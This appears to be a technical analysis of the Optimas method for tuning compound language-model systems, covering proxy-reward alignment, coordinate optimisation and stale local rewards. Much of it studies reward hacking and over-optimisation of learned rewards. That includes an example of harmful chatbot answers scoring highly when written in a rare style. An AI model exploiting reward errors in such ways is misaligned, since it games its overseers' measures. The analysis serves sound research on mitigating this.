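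Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot. Suppose cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner, but the robot's reward is 1 for each room. This reward never ranks a less valuable room above a more valuable one. But it gives the robot 2 for cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, and only 1 for cleaning the kitchen, worth 3. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an optimiser can choose any random mixture of behaviours, a non-constant proxy is safe from such reversals only if it ranks all the mixtures in the same order as the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) interprets this as requiring the proxy to equal the true reward up to scaling, and considers that too restrictive for a practical definition of reward hacking.

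Reversals can't occur when the local reward is a linear function of the expected global reward, with the same positive slope for every question, because the average local reward then rises exactly when the average global reward does. Theorem 4.1's noise model gives a local reward of this form, so the theorem's conclusion holds under that model despite the error in the lemma. A nearly linear local reward still limits how much global reward can be lost, which ranking accuracy alone can't do. If, after rescaling and adding the same constant for every candidate prompt, each prompt's average local reward is within 0.02 of its average global reward, then the prompt with the highest average local reward has an average global reward at most 0.04 below the best prompt's.

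The problem doesn't arise when the optimiser chooses separately for each question. The system for PubMedQA uses a local reward to select a language model for each medical question, so only the ranking of the models matters. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model for choosing among responses only has to preserve their order. That is enough for choosing between responses to one request, but not for choosing a prompt, which affects many requests at once.

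The counterexample's assumptions are realistic for at least one of the five systems, Amazon. Its recommendations are either right or wrong, and Wu and colleagues count two system runs for each comparison, or one for each candidate. It's harder to say how often reversals would happen in practice. Log-odds are nearly linear in the success rate between about 20% and 80%, so the distortion is worst for questions that the system nearly always gets right or wrong. There may be many such questions, but they mostly produce ties, and a model trained on limited data probably wouldn't learn scores as extreme as the ideal ones. Optimas also tests each new configuration on the whole system before keeping it, which could catch a large drop.

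Labels from single runs can cause a worse problem when the global reward allows partial credit, as F1 does. Suppose hint A always leads to an F1 of 0.60, while hint B leads to 0.70 in 60% of runs and 0 in the rest. B's expected F1 is only 0.42, but it wins 60% of single-run comparisons. The local reward that minimises the loss therefore ranks B above A, so it isn't aligned with the global reward. If the system averaged ten runs for each hint, B would win only about 5% of comparisons.

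A different loss could avoid both problems without extra runs. Training could use squared error to fit the gap between the two local rewards to the gap between the two global rewards, instead of recording only which output won. Noise in single runs averages out in this loss, so the ideal local reward is the expected global reward plus a constant for each question. Ties would also count as evidence that two outputs are about equally good. Experiments would have to test whether a model learns as well from these noisier targets.

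### Tuning one component at a time

The second result, Theorem 4.2, concerns where the process ends. If every local reward is ideal, tuning a component to maximise its local reward also maximises the expected global reward with the other components held fixed. Optimas is then doing *coordinate maximisation*, which improves one group of variables at a time, like climbing a hill by walking only north–south or east–west and stopping at the highest point on each line.

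Let $l(\mathbf{v})$ be the expected global reward of the joint configuration $\mathbf{v}$. The theorem states that the process converges to a configuration $\mathbf{v}^*$ that satisfies

$$l(\mathbf{v}^*) \ge l(\mathbf{v}_k, \mathbf{v}^*_{-k})$$

for every component $k$ and every alternative configuration $\mathbf{v}_k$ of it, where $\mathbf{v}^*_{-k}$ is the configuration of all the other components. In other words, nobody can improve the system by changing one component.

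The proof first argues that discrete settings, such as prompts and the number of passages, eventually stop changing, because there are finitely many combinations and every change raises the expected reward. This argument works for HotpotQA, where all the settings are discrete. It is incomplete for a system like Amazon, which also has trainable weights, because the same prompt could come back repeatedly, with better weights each time, without the reward ever falling.

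For continuous settings, the proof relies on a theorem by Tseng, in *Convergence of a Block Coordinate Descent Method for Nondifferentiable Minimization*. Optimas departs from its conditions in several ways:

- Each step must find the exact optimum for one component. Optimas tries about three candidate prompts per step, or runs reinforcement learning for a small number of updates.
- Wu and colleagues assume that each component has a unique best configuration, given the others. Two differently worded prompts can work equally well, though, and reordering the units inside a neural network changes its weights but not its outputs.
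- The relevant part of Tseng's theorem requires the method to go through the components in a fixed cycle, but Optimas picks one at random each time. This probably matters least, because random choice still returns to every component again and again.

Without conditions of this kind, coordinate optimisation can cycle forever without approaching even a local solution, as in an example by Powell that Tseng cites. Optimas should avoid this cycling because it keeps a change only if the score on validation questions goes up. But it may well stop before reaching the point the theorem describes, for instance if none of the three prompts it tries is an improvement.

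### Getting stuck at a poor combination

Even if Optimas met all of these conditions, it could end at a poor configuration. Suppose the hint generator can write its hints in format A or format B, and the answer generator can have a prompt that expects A or B. The system's expected score is:

| | Answer generator expects A | Answer generator expects B |
|---|---|---|
| Hint generator writes A | 1 | 0 |
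| Hint generator writes B | 0 | 10 |

If the system starts with both components on A, changing either one alone lowers the score from 1 to 0, so aligned local rewards for the hint generator and the answer generator must both prefer A. Each component also has a unique best choice given the other, as Theorem 4.2 requires. The theorem's conclusion holds, but the system stays at a score of 1 when it could reach 10.

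More data or better local rewards wouldn't help, because the local rewards are already correct about every change to a single component. Updating them as the system changes wouldn't help either, since the system never changes. Testing the whole system before accepting a change would also reject the first step towards B.

Factored systems have the same limitation. Tumer and Wolpert note that a point can be a maximum along every coordinate but not in a diagonal direction, which corresponds to changing several agents at once.

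The order of tuning can also determine the result. In the "climbing game", which Claus and Boutilier proposed in 1998, two agents each choose A, B or C and share a payoff. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) uses this version:

| | Second agent: A | Second agent: B | Second agent: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: A | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| First agent: B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
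| First agent: C | 11 | −30 | 0 |

Suppose both agents start at A and take turns choosing their best action. If the first agent starts, it moves to C for the highest payoff, 11. If the second agent starts, it moves to B for a payoff of 6. The first agent then also moves to B, which raises the payoff to 7, and neither agent can improve on that by moving alone. Optimas picks its components at random, so in a system like this the final score would depend partly on the order in which it picks them. *QSIM* (2026), which uses the same payoffs, notes that many learning algorithms get stuck at safer choices or fail to settle on the best one.

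Difference rewards can reduce the problem when agents explore. *A Replicator Dynamics Analysis of Difference Evaluation Functions* (Colby and Tumer, 2015) studies agents that choose actions at random and gradually shift towards those that yield higher rewards. Colby and Tumer prove that if the best joint outcome requires an action that currently yields a below-average reward, agents are more likely to choose that action after one step of learning with difference rewards than with the global reward.

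The improvement may still not be enough to reach the better format. In the example with two formats, suppose each component chooses B 5% of the time. After one step of Colby and Tumer's learning rule, that share falls to 2.7% with the global reward and to 4.8% with difference rewards. Both versions move away from B, the better format, because B becomes the better choice for one component only when the other uses it more than one time in eleven (about 9%).

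Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their updates "do not guarantee global optimality in non-convex problems", meaning problems that can have several separate peaks, and describe this as a standard limitation of non-convex optimisation. Guaranteeing the best configuration would need further assumptions, and they mention the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition as one. Roughly, it requires the reward to keep sloping upwards everywhere except at a global maximum. The condition makes sense for continuous weights but has no direct meaning for a choice between two prompts.

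The Optimas paper is right that the limitation isn't unique to its method, but some methods are less exposed to it. DSPy, one of the prompt-tuning systems the paper compares with Optimas, can revise the instructions of several components together, so it could in principle switch both components to B in one step.

An engineer could add such joint changes to Optimas, but the search would be larger. With three new candidate prompts for each of HotpotQA's four language-model components, there are 12 ways to change one prompt and 54 ways to change two. The local rewards would be little help in choosing among the 54, because each one learns from runs in which the other components keep their current configurations. In the example with two formats, both local rewards would give B the lower score, so the engineer would have to run the whole system to discover that the pair works.

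## How optimisation pressure exploits errors in a learned reward

A system can get stuck at a poor combination even when its local rewards are correct for every change they score. Learned rewards also contain errors, and an optimiser looking for high scores tends to find outputs whose scores are too high. Searching harder makes these errors matter more and can eventually make the system worse.

### Picking the highest score

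Suppose the hint generator in the HotpotQA pipeline writes *n* hints for each question, and the system keeps the one with the highest local reward. This is *best-of-n sampling*. The hints are of three kinds:

| Kind of hint | Share of hints | Local reward | Expected F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Good | 28% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Overrated | 2% | 0.9 | 0 |

The local reward gives 98% of hints exactly the right score. Its ranking accuracy is 91%, about the same as the best figure for any of the five Optimas systems. But the system picks an overrated hint whenever at least one of the *n* hints is overrated, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

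| Hints per question (*n*) | Average local reward of the chosen hint | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.08 |

The local reward keeps rising with more hints, but F1 peaks at five. With 15 or more, F1 is lower than if the system used the first hint it wrote.

Not all errors cause a fall. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the true reward of the chosen output then rises in proportion to its score, with slope

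$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. The best of ten outputs scores about 2.2 standard deviations of true reward above average, but its true reward is only about 1.1 standard deviations above average. Picking from more outputs still raises the true reward. The true reward falls only if bad outputs become more common among the very highest scores, as the overrated hints do.

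*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works out when this happens if answers are either right or wrong and the scores of each group are normally distributed. Accuracy first rises and later falls if right answers have the higher average score ($\mu_c > \mu_w$) but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out ($\sigma_w > \sigma_c$). Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the two average scores and $s$ the gap between the two standard deviations. The turning point is roughly at

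$$n^\star = e^{\Delta^2 / 2s^2}.$$

If the averages are 1 apart, $n^\star$ is about 7 when the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 260 when they differ by 0.3. An engineer would rarely know the standard deviations precisely enough to predict a safe *n* from this formula.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible patterns: the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

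### Measuring optimisation pressure

Researchers usually measure how far an optimiser has moved a model by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between its new behaviour $\pi$ and its original behaviour $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is 0 if the model's output probabilities have not changed. If the model now always produces an output that it used to produce one time in ten, the divergence is log 10, or 2.30 nats.

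For best-of-n sampling there is a simple formula. Let *u* be the share of possible outputs that score lower than a given output. A random output has a *u* spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the best of *n* has density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is therefore

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This gives 0.43 nats for the best of 3, 1.40 for the best of 10 and 5.91 for the best of 1,000.

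Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence, although many papers had treated it as exact. It is accurate when the same output rarely appears twice among the *n* samples. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples are drawn.

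Optimisation methods with the same KL divergence from the original model can carry different risks. Best-of-n sampling can multiply an output's probability by at most *n*, because an output has to be sampled before it can be selected. Selecting the highest-scoring of three hints per question raises the share of overrated hints from 2% to just under 6%. A different optimiser could raise it to 25% with the same KL divergence of 0.43 nats.

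### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward changes as the KL divergence grows. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

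They expressed the gold score in terms of the distance $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, setting the starting score to zero:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast the score rises and $\beta$ how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, so the whole gain is lost at four times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls more gradually, returning to zero at *e* times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

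Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold near the start because it implies an infinitely steep rise there.

Larger proxies allowed higher gold scores, mainly because $\beta$ fell steadily with size. More training data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. That threshold doesn't apply everywhere. Wu and colleagues began with only 60 pairs per component for the Amazon system, yet the local rewards reached a ranking accuracy of 85%. A newer base model probably helped, and the comparisons may have been easier.

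Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mostly from patterns that hold in the training data but fail outside it, such as a link between an answer's length and its quality. The independent noise described above could not produce the decline.

Reinforcement learning reached a similar gold score to best-of-*n* sampling only at a much larger KL divergence. In best-of-*n* sampling the divergence grows with the logarithm of *n*, while in reinforcement learning it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike. KL divergence is therefore useful for following one optimiser over time, but a poor way to compare different optimisers.

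The gold model is also a learned reward, so the experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. In a compound system, this corresponds to the gap between the local and global rewards. The gap between the global reward and the intended goal would add to the losses these curves predict.

### What later experiments changed

Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied DPO and the related methods IPO and SLiC. They trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to compare the results with the dataset's own summaries. The models' win rate rose and then fell as they moved further from their starting point. With loose limits on KL divergence, the models performed best after training on only a quarter of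 the data. SysDPO probably carries the same risk.

Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in *d* fitted about as well as Gao's formula. The general shape of the curve is therefore better established than its exact formula. The two studies also differed on the effect of model size. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold scores of language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, was less prone to over-optimisation.

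Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Let *M* be the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* the limit on KL divergence. In their theoretical model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}.$$

Raising *K* far above log *M* therefore brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. More data helps, but slowly, since increasing *M* from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

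Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and best-of-*n* sampling with *n* up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, a difference too small to favour either. The evidence for the square root is better for the two larger proxies.

The theory explains why gains stop growing but not why they reverse. In its main construction, the proxy is the average true reward given all the data, and maximising that estimate can't lower the expected true reward. The decline occurs because a real reward model is a worse estimate.

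The most recent of these studies is relevant to how engineers choose a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing between two stories, and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold judge on a fixed set of story pairs, but the models trained with the immediate judges reached higher peak quality in seven of eight matched comparisons.

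In one run, a writer trained with a reasoning judge reached an Elo rating (a score calculated from wins and losses) of 803 and then dropped to 501. At the same point in training, a writer trained with an off-the-shelf version of that judge had a rating of 542. Yet the off-the-shelf judge agreed with the gold judge on only 60% of pairs, compared with 83% for the trained judge.

This is good evidence that a reward's accuracy on fixed pairs does not reliably predict how well it holds up under optimisation. It is weaker evidence against reasoning judges, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, the gold judge was itself an immediate judge, and a small follow-up with another judge was inconclusive.

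Raychev and colleagues also found that larger judges trained better writers, in line with Gao's results for larger proxies. This complicates Wu and colleagues' advice to save money by using small local reward models. They based that advice on ranking accuracy, which was no higher for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 1 billion, but the larger model might still be harder to exploit during optimisation.

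### When a proxy is unhackable

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy *unhackable* if switching to a behaviour with a higher proxy score never lowers the true reward. When an optimiser can mix behaviours freely, a non-constant proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviours as the true reward does. To see why, suppose the proxy gives behaviours A and B the same score, but A is truly better. If some behaviour C has a higher proxy score than both, the optimiser can follow B most of the time and C very occasionally. This mixture scores slightly higher than A on the proxy, but if C is rare enough, it is still truly worse than A. If C has a lower proxy score, mixing a little of it into A produces a mixture that scores slightly lower than B on the proxy but is still truly better than B.

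The result still holds if the optimiser only considers behaviours whose reward is close to the maximum.

However, Skalse and colleagues also prove that when a system chooses from a finite list of behaviours that are not all equivalent, there is some unhackable proxy that neither scores them all the same nor simply copies the true reward's ranking. In their example, a cleaning robot earns 1 for each room it cleans. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, any two rooms are worth more than any one, so a higher reward always means a better result. The robot's reward becomes hackable only when one room is worth more than two others together.

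An imperfect local reward can be safe for a search over three prompts, because the search only chooses from a short list. Reinforcement learning on weights can shift the probabilities of many outputs by small amounts, which is much closer to the case where a reward is safe only if it orders outputs perfectly. A reward learned from about a hundred comparisons will not order them perfectly.

But a hackable reward won't necessarily cause harm. An optimiser may never find the behaviour that exploits it, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. *Correlated Proxies* proposes a more practical definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Under this definition, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under the original behaviour, but maximising it earns less true reward than that behaviour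 did. The local reward in the hint example is hackable in this sense too. Its correlation with F1 is 0.34, but maximising it means always choosing overrated hints, which lowers F1 from 0.45 to 0.

### Accurate on its data, bad when optimised

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) studied learned rewards with a small average error on their training distribution. They measured the result of optimisation by *regret*, which is how far the true reward achieved falls short of the best possible, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst possible. An *error-regret mismatch* occurs when a learned reward has low error but the behaviour that maximises it has high regret.

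They also show that a small enough error guarantees low regret, as long as every possible output has some chance of appearing in the training data. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives a bound on the error that shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest output. If that probability is one in a million and the tolerable regret is 10%, the average error must be below about 0.00000007 of the reward's range for the guarantee to hold. A language model can produce outputs far rarer than one in a million, which would make the bound even smaller.

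The negative result instead starts from a fixed level of average error. If a bad behaviour produces outputs that are rare enough in the training data, then some reward function has an average error below that level and still makes the behaviour optimal.

For example, suppose 1 in 1,000 of the hint generator's hints is only two words long and leads to an F1 of 0, while every other hint leads to 0.6. A local reward correctly scores the other hints at 0.6 but gives two-word hints a score of 1. Its average error is only 0.001. However, the hint generator maximises this reward by writing two-word hints every time, which gives an F1 of 0 and the worst possible regret.

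The training data would probably not expose the mistake. A dataset of 100 pairs contains 200 hints, and there is an 82% chance that none of them is two words long. The harm depends on the optimiser. Best-of-3 sampling would select a two-word hint for only about 0.3% of questions, but reinforcement learning could make nearly every hint two words long after sampling some that score well.

Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests. Its reward model might wrongly give a high score to harmful answers written in a very rare style, such as one that replaces every space with a cat emoji. There are too many possible styles for any training set to cover. Fluri and colleagues prove that similar failures remain possible even when training penalises KL divergence, a common safeguard.

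These worst-case results show that a reward with low error can have a disastrous optimum, but not that training is likely to produce one. Neural networks often generalise sensibly to rare inputs, and Fluri describes the difference between the worst case and practice as an open question.

### Prompts, settings and weights

The three kinds of optimiser in Optimas apply very different amounts of pressure. Prompt search normally compares three candidates per step. If the candidates are independent draws from the same prompt writer, the distribution of the best of three has a KL divergence of at most 0.43 nats from that of a random pick. With ten candidates, the limit would be 1.40 nats.

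The same limits apply to the component's outputs because, by the data-processing inequality, running the chosen prompt through a language model can't increase the divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses inequalities of this kind to extend the best-of-n bound to a wider class of models.

But the limits can make prompt search look safer than it is, because they cover only the effect of choosing among new prompts, while the local reward was trained on outputs from the old one. If all three candidate prompts lead to very short hints, the outputs will be far from the training data whichever one is chosen. The pressure can also build up over rounds. Ten rounds of choosing the best of three could add up to 4.3 nats, about as much as choosing the best of 200 once.

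The search over discrete settings can apply much less optimisation pressure. Wu and colleagues choose each value with a probability proportional to the exponential of its local reward. For the HotpotQA retriever, they searched *k* values of 1, 5, 10 and 25. With the average local rewards they report, the probabilities would be 22%, 27%, 27% and 24%. This is almost the same as choosing at random, so the local reward would have little effect on the choice, whether or not it was accurate. Rewards on individual questions may differ more between values of *k* than the averages do, which would make the choice more selective.

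Reinforcement learning on weights, which Optimas uses only in the Amazon system, has no built-in limit like the one for best-of-n sampling. Each update starts from the model produced by the last one, so small changes can accumulate into a large one. The theory therefore suggests that, of the five systems, the Amazon system is the most likely to over-optimise a local reward.

### The test with more prompt candidates

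Wu and colleagues did vary the amount of pressure in one experiment, by changing the number of candidate prompts per step on HotpotQA:

| Candidate prompts per step | KL limit per step (nats) | Final F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.282 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.195 |
| 7 | 1.09 | 0.297 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.241 |

They conclude that a modest number of candidates is enough. The scores go down, up and down again, which doesn't match the single rise and fall in Gao's curves, so the drop from 7 candidates to 10 may not be over-optimisation.

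The differences may be largely due to chance. Wu and colleagues give one score for each setting, with no error bars. If they used the usual 100 test questions, the standard error of each score could be as high as 0.045. Prompt search is also random, so repeating it with the same number of candidates could produce a different prompt and a different score.

The table also omits the local rewards of the winning prompts. Over-optimisation would mean the local reward rose while F1 fell. If the local reward fell or stayed the same, the low scores need another explanation, such as a poor batch of candidates.

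All four scores are below the 0.338 that the untuned pipeline achieved in the main experiment, and far below the 0.505 that Optimas reached there. The first row uses the default setting of three candidates, so it should be close to 0.505, but it is 0.22 lower. The two experiments probably differed in some other way, which Wu and colleagues don't explain.

The results therefore don't show over-optimisation, but they don't rule it out either. Even ten candidates is weak optimisation pressure for a single step, and this much noise could easily hide a moderate effect. A more informative test would repeat the search several times at each setting, use well over ten candidates, and record both the local reward and F1 of every winning prompt on fresh questions.

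## Why local rewards go stale, and how online adaptation updates them

A local reward can become less accurate even when no optimiser is exploiting it. It predicts how the rest of the system will use a component's output, so a change to any other component can make its predictions wrong. Optimas collects a few new comparisons as the system changes and trains the local rewards on them. This *online adaptation* probably helps, but Wu and colleagues did not measure by how much. It can correct only errors that appear in the new comparisons.

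### Two ways a change spoils other rewards

The first problem affects components upstream of the change. Suppose the answer generator in the HotpotQA pipeline at first repeats most of what its hints contain. Long hints lead to long answers with a low F1, so the hint generator's local reward learns to favour short hints. Optimas then finds a better prompt for the answer generator, which tells it to reply with only the name or date requested. Long hints no longer make the answers long, and the extra context helps the answer generator pick the right date:

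| Hint | F1 with the old answer generator | F1 with the new answer generator |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Long, with context | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The hint generator hasn't changed, but its local reward now ranks these hints in the wrong order because the comparisons used to train that reward are out of date.

The second problem affects components downstream of the change. Suppose Optimas raises the number of passages the retriever fetches from 1 to 10. The hint generator's local reward was trained only on hints written from a single passage. It may have learned that a good hint names the person in the passage, which worked when there was only one person to name. With ten passages, such a hint may name the wrong person. The old comparisons are still correct here, since a hint written from one passage would lead to the same answer as before, but they don't cover hints written from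 ten.

More data may not fully solve the second problem. The reward model accepts at most 2,048 tokens, and the values tried for *k* include 25 passages. If passages average 100 words, 25 of them exceed the limit, and the reward model scores a hint without everything the hint generator received.

In a chain like the HotpotQA pipeline, every change affects the rewards of all the other components in one of these two ways:

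| Component changed | Rewards with outdated comparisons | Rewards with unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Question rewriter | None | The other four |
| Retriever | Question rewriter, information extractor | Hint generator, answer generator |
| Answer generator | The other four | None |

Components that work in parallel can also make each other's comparisons outdated. In the STaRK-Prime system, one component scores documents by their text, another scores them by their relations to other items, and an aggregator combines the scores. A new prompt for the text scorer changes the final ranking that results from a given relation score, even though neither scorer receives the other's output.

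### When a better part makes a worse system

Engineers met this kind of dependence before language model pipelines were common. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes *self-defeating improvements*, in which a new version of one model does better on its own test, but a model that uses its output does worse, even after engineers retrain the second model on the new output.

Their main example is a vision system of the sort a self-driving car might use. One model compares the images from two cameras and estimates the disparity, which is how far each point shifts between them. The system converts disparity into distance, and two other models use the result to detect cars and pedestrians. The researchers replaced the disparity model with one that had a lower average error and retrained both detectors:

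| | Old disparity model | New disparity model |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity error (lower is better) | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| Car detection (average precision) | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Pedestrian detection (average precision) | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrian detection, trained only on pedestrians within 20 metres | 30.53 | 34.20 |

The two falls seem to have different causes. The new disparity model is more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, and most cars are far away, so the improvement rewarded by its test mattered little for detecting cars. The fall in pedestrian detection is harder to explain this way, because the test covered only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the disparity estimates had improved. But the detector's training data included distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier. When these were left out of the training data, the new disparity model gave better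 results than the old one.

With a second type of detector, the fall for cars was slightly smaller and pedestrian detection barely changed, so the size of the effect depends a lot on the downstream model.

*Fixes That Fail* also describes cases in which two upstream models either make errors that cancel out or supply different information, so improving one can remove something the downstream model relied on. The STaRK-Prime system could fail this way if a new prompt made the relation scorer more accurate but also made its scores nearly identical to the text scorer's.

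Local rewards should prevent the failure seen in car detection, since they predict the final score instead of a component's accuracy on its own task. But they can do this only while their predictions are up to date. The pedestrian result shows that retraining everything downstream of a change doesn't always recover the lost performance.

Making several changes at once can cause further problems. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a self-improving system for detecting fake medical images. One version accepted seven changes in one batch, each safe on its own. Afterwards it recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fake ones, and it did not recover in ten more rounds. Optimas avoids this risk by changing one component at a time.

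### Offline training, then small updates

Optimas trains its local rewards in two stages. Before any tuning, it collects comparisons for every component under the initial configuration and trains the rewards until they stop improving. During tuning, it runs the system on a small batch of inputs, 20 by default, to collect fresh comparisons. It mixes these with a buffer of comparisons from earlier batches and trains the existing rewards further on the mixture. Wu and colleagues use the buffer to keep training stable and get more use out of each comparison.

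This takes far fewer runs than starting again after every change, but adaptation still accounts for a large part of the total. For the Amazon system, Wu and colleagues count 120 runs for the initial training, 100 for adaptation (five updates, each with ten pairs at two runs per pair) and about 93 for testing new configurations. They describe the ten pairs as "per component", but with three components that would take 300 runs. Either each update refreshed only one reward or the count is too low. An undercount seems more likely, because the initial training figure falls short in the same way, and all three rewards certainly needed training then.

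The order of the steps differs between versions of the paper. In the October 2025 version, Optimas picks a component, updates its local reward with fresh comparisons, and then tunes the component. In the pseudocode of the February 2026 version, it tunes the component first and updates the rewards only if it accepts the change. The main text of the later version still describes the earlier order, so it's unclear which order the experiments used. The Amazon figures include seven tests of new configurations and five reward updates, which would fit the newer order if Optimas accepted five of the seven changes.

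Optimas updates a component's local reward before tuning that component, so the reward is current when the optimiser uses it, however many other components have changed since the last update. The other rewards stay out of date until Optimas picks their components. For most components this is harmless, because the system doesn't use their rewards between tuning steps. The PubMedQA system is an exception, because it uses local rewards to choose a language model for every question it answers. If Optimas changes the prompt of the component that writes the final answer, the system will keep using an outdated reward to choose models.

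Updating the rewards only after an accepted change avoids collecting new comparisons when the system has not changed. But each update must cover every reward that the change affected. If it covers only the reward of the component that just changed, Optimas may next tune a component whose reward is stale. The pseudocode updates the rewards as a set but does not specify how many comparisons each component contributes.

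The newer order also does not use the information in a rejected change. A rejection often means that the local reward predicted an improvement but the whole system did not improve, which is good evidence of an error in the reward. The pseudocode leaves the rewards unchanged, so the same reward may score a similar prompt highly the next time Optimas picks that component. The older order would collect new comparisons first, although these would come from the current prompt and might not resemble the outputs that caused the problem.

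### What to do with old comparisons

The buffer is useful when the inputs are unfamiliar, because the old comparisons are still correct and help the reward retain what it learned. But when the comparisons are outdated, the reward keeps training on wrong labels from the buffer.

Suppose short hints won 80% of comparisons with long ones before the answer generator changed, and long hints win 80% afterwards. The buffer holds 60 old pairs, the number that Optimas initially collected for each component of the Amazon system, and each update adds ten new ones. After the first update, short hints have won 48 + 2 = 50 comparisons and long hints 12 + 8 = 20. If every pair counts equally, the reward will still learn to prefer short hints. The win counts are equal after six updates and long hints lead after seven, but the Amazon run had only five updates.

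An engineer can speed this up by giving old pairs less weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) adapts direct preference optimisation to preferences that change over time. It multiplies the contribution of each pair by a factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, for every time step since someone collected it:

$$\text{weight of pair } i = \gamma^{\,T-1-t_i},$$

where $t_i$ is the time of collection and $T-1$ is the most recent step. In the example, a $\gamma$ of 0.5 per update would put long hints ahead at the third update instead of the seventh. The drawback is that the reward then has less data to learn from. With ten new pairs per update, the combined weight of all the new pairs never exceeds that of 20 fresh ones, which is very few when the labels are noisy.

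*Learning to Fold* (2026) describes a prize-winning system for folding clothes with a robot, which uses a $\gamma$ of 0.98 to train less often on old attempts. This value would bring the reversal forward only from the seventh update to the sixth. The system predicts whether an attempt will succeed, and these predictions go out of date because they depend on the robot's current behaviour. A second signal, which tracks how much of the task is complete, depends much less on the robot's behaviour, and the system uses it at full strength however old the data are.

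Wu and colleagues describe a single buffer policy for all components, but Optimas could make a similar distinction. After a change to the retriever, Optimas could keep old pairs for the hint generator and answer generator at full weight and give less weight to those for the question rewriter and information extractor.

Another option is to correct the old labels. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) trains a traffic-light controller with a learned reward and recalculates the rewards of all its stored experience whenever the reward model changes. This takes little compute because only the reward model has to run again. In Optimas, the equivalent would be to run the stored outputs through the new downstream components. Relabelling a pair of hints this way takes two runs of the answer generator, while collecting a new pair takes seven component runs. For a pair of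 rewritten questions, relabelling takes eight component runs and collecting a new pair takes ten, so the engineer might as well collect new data.

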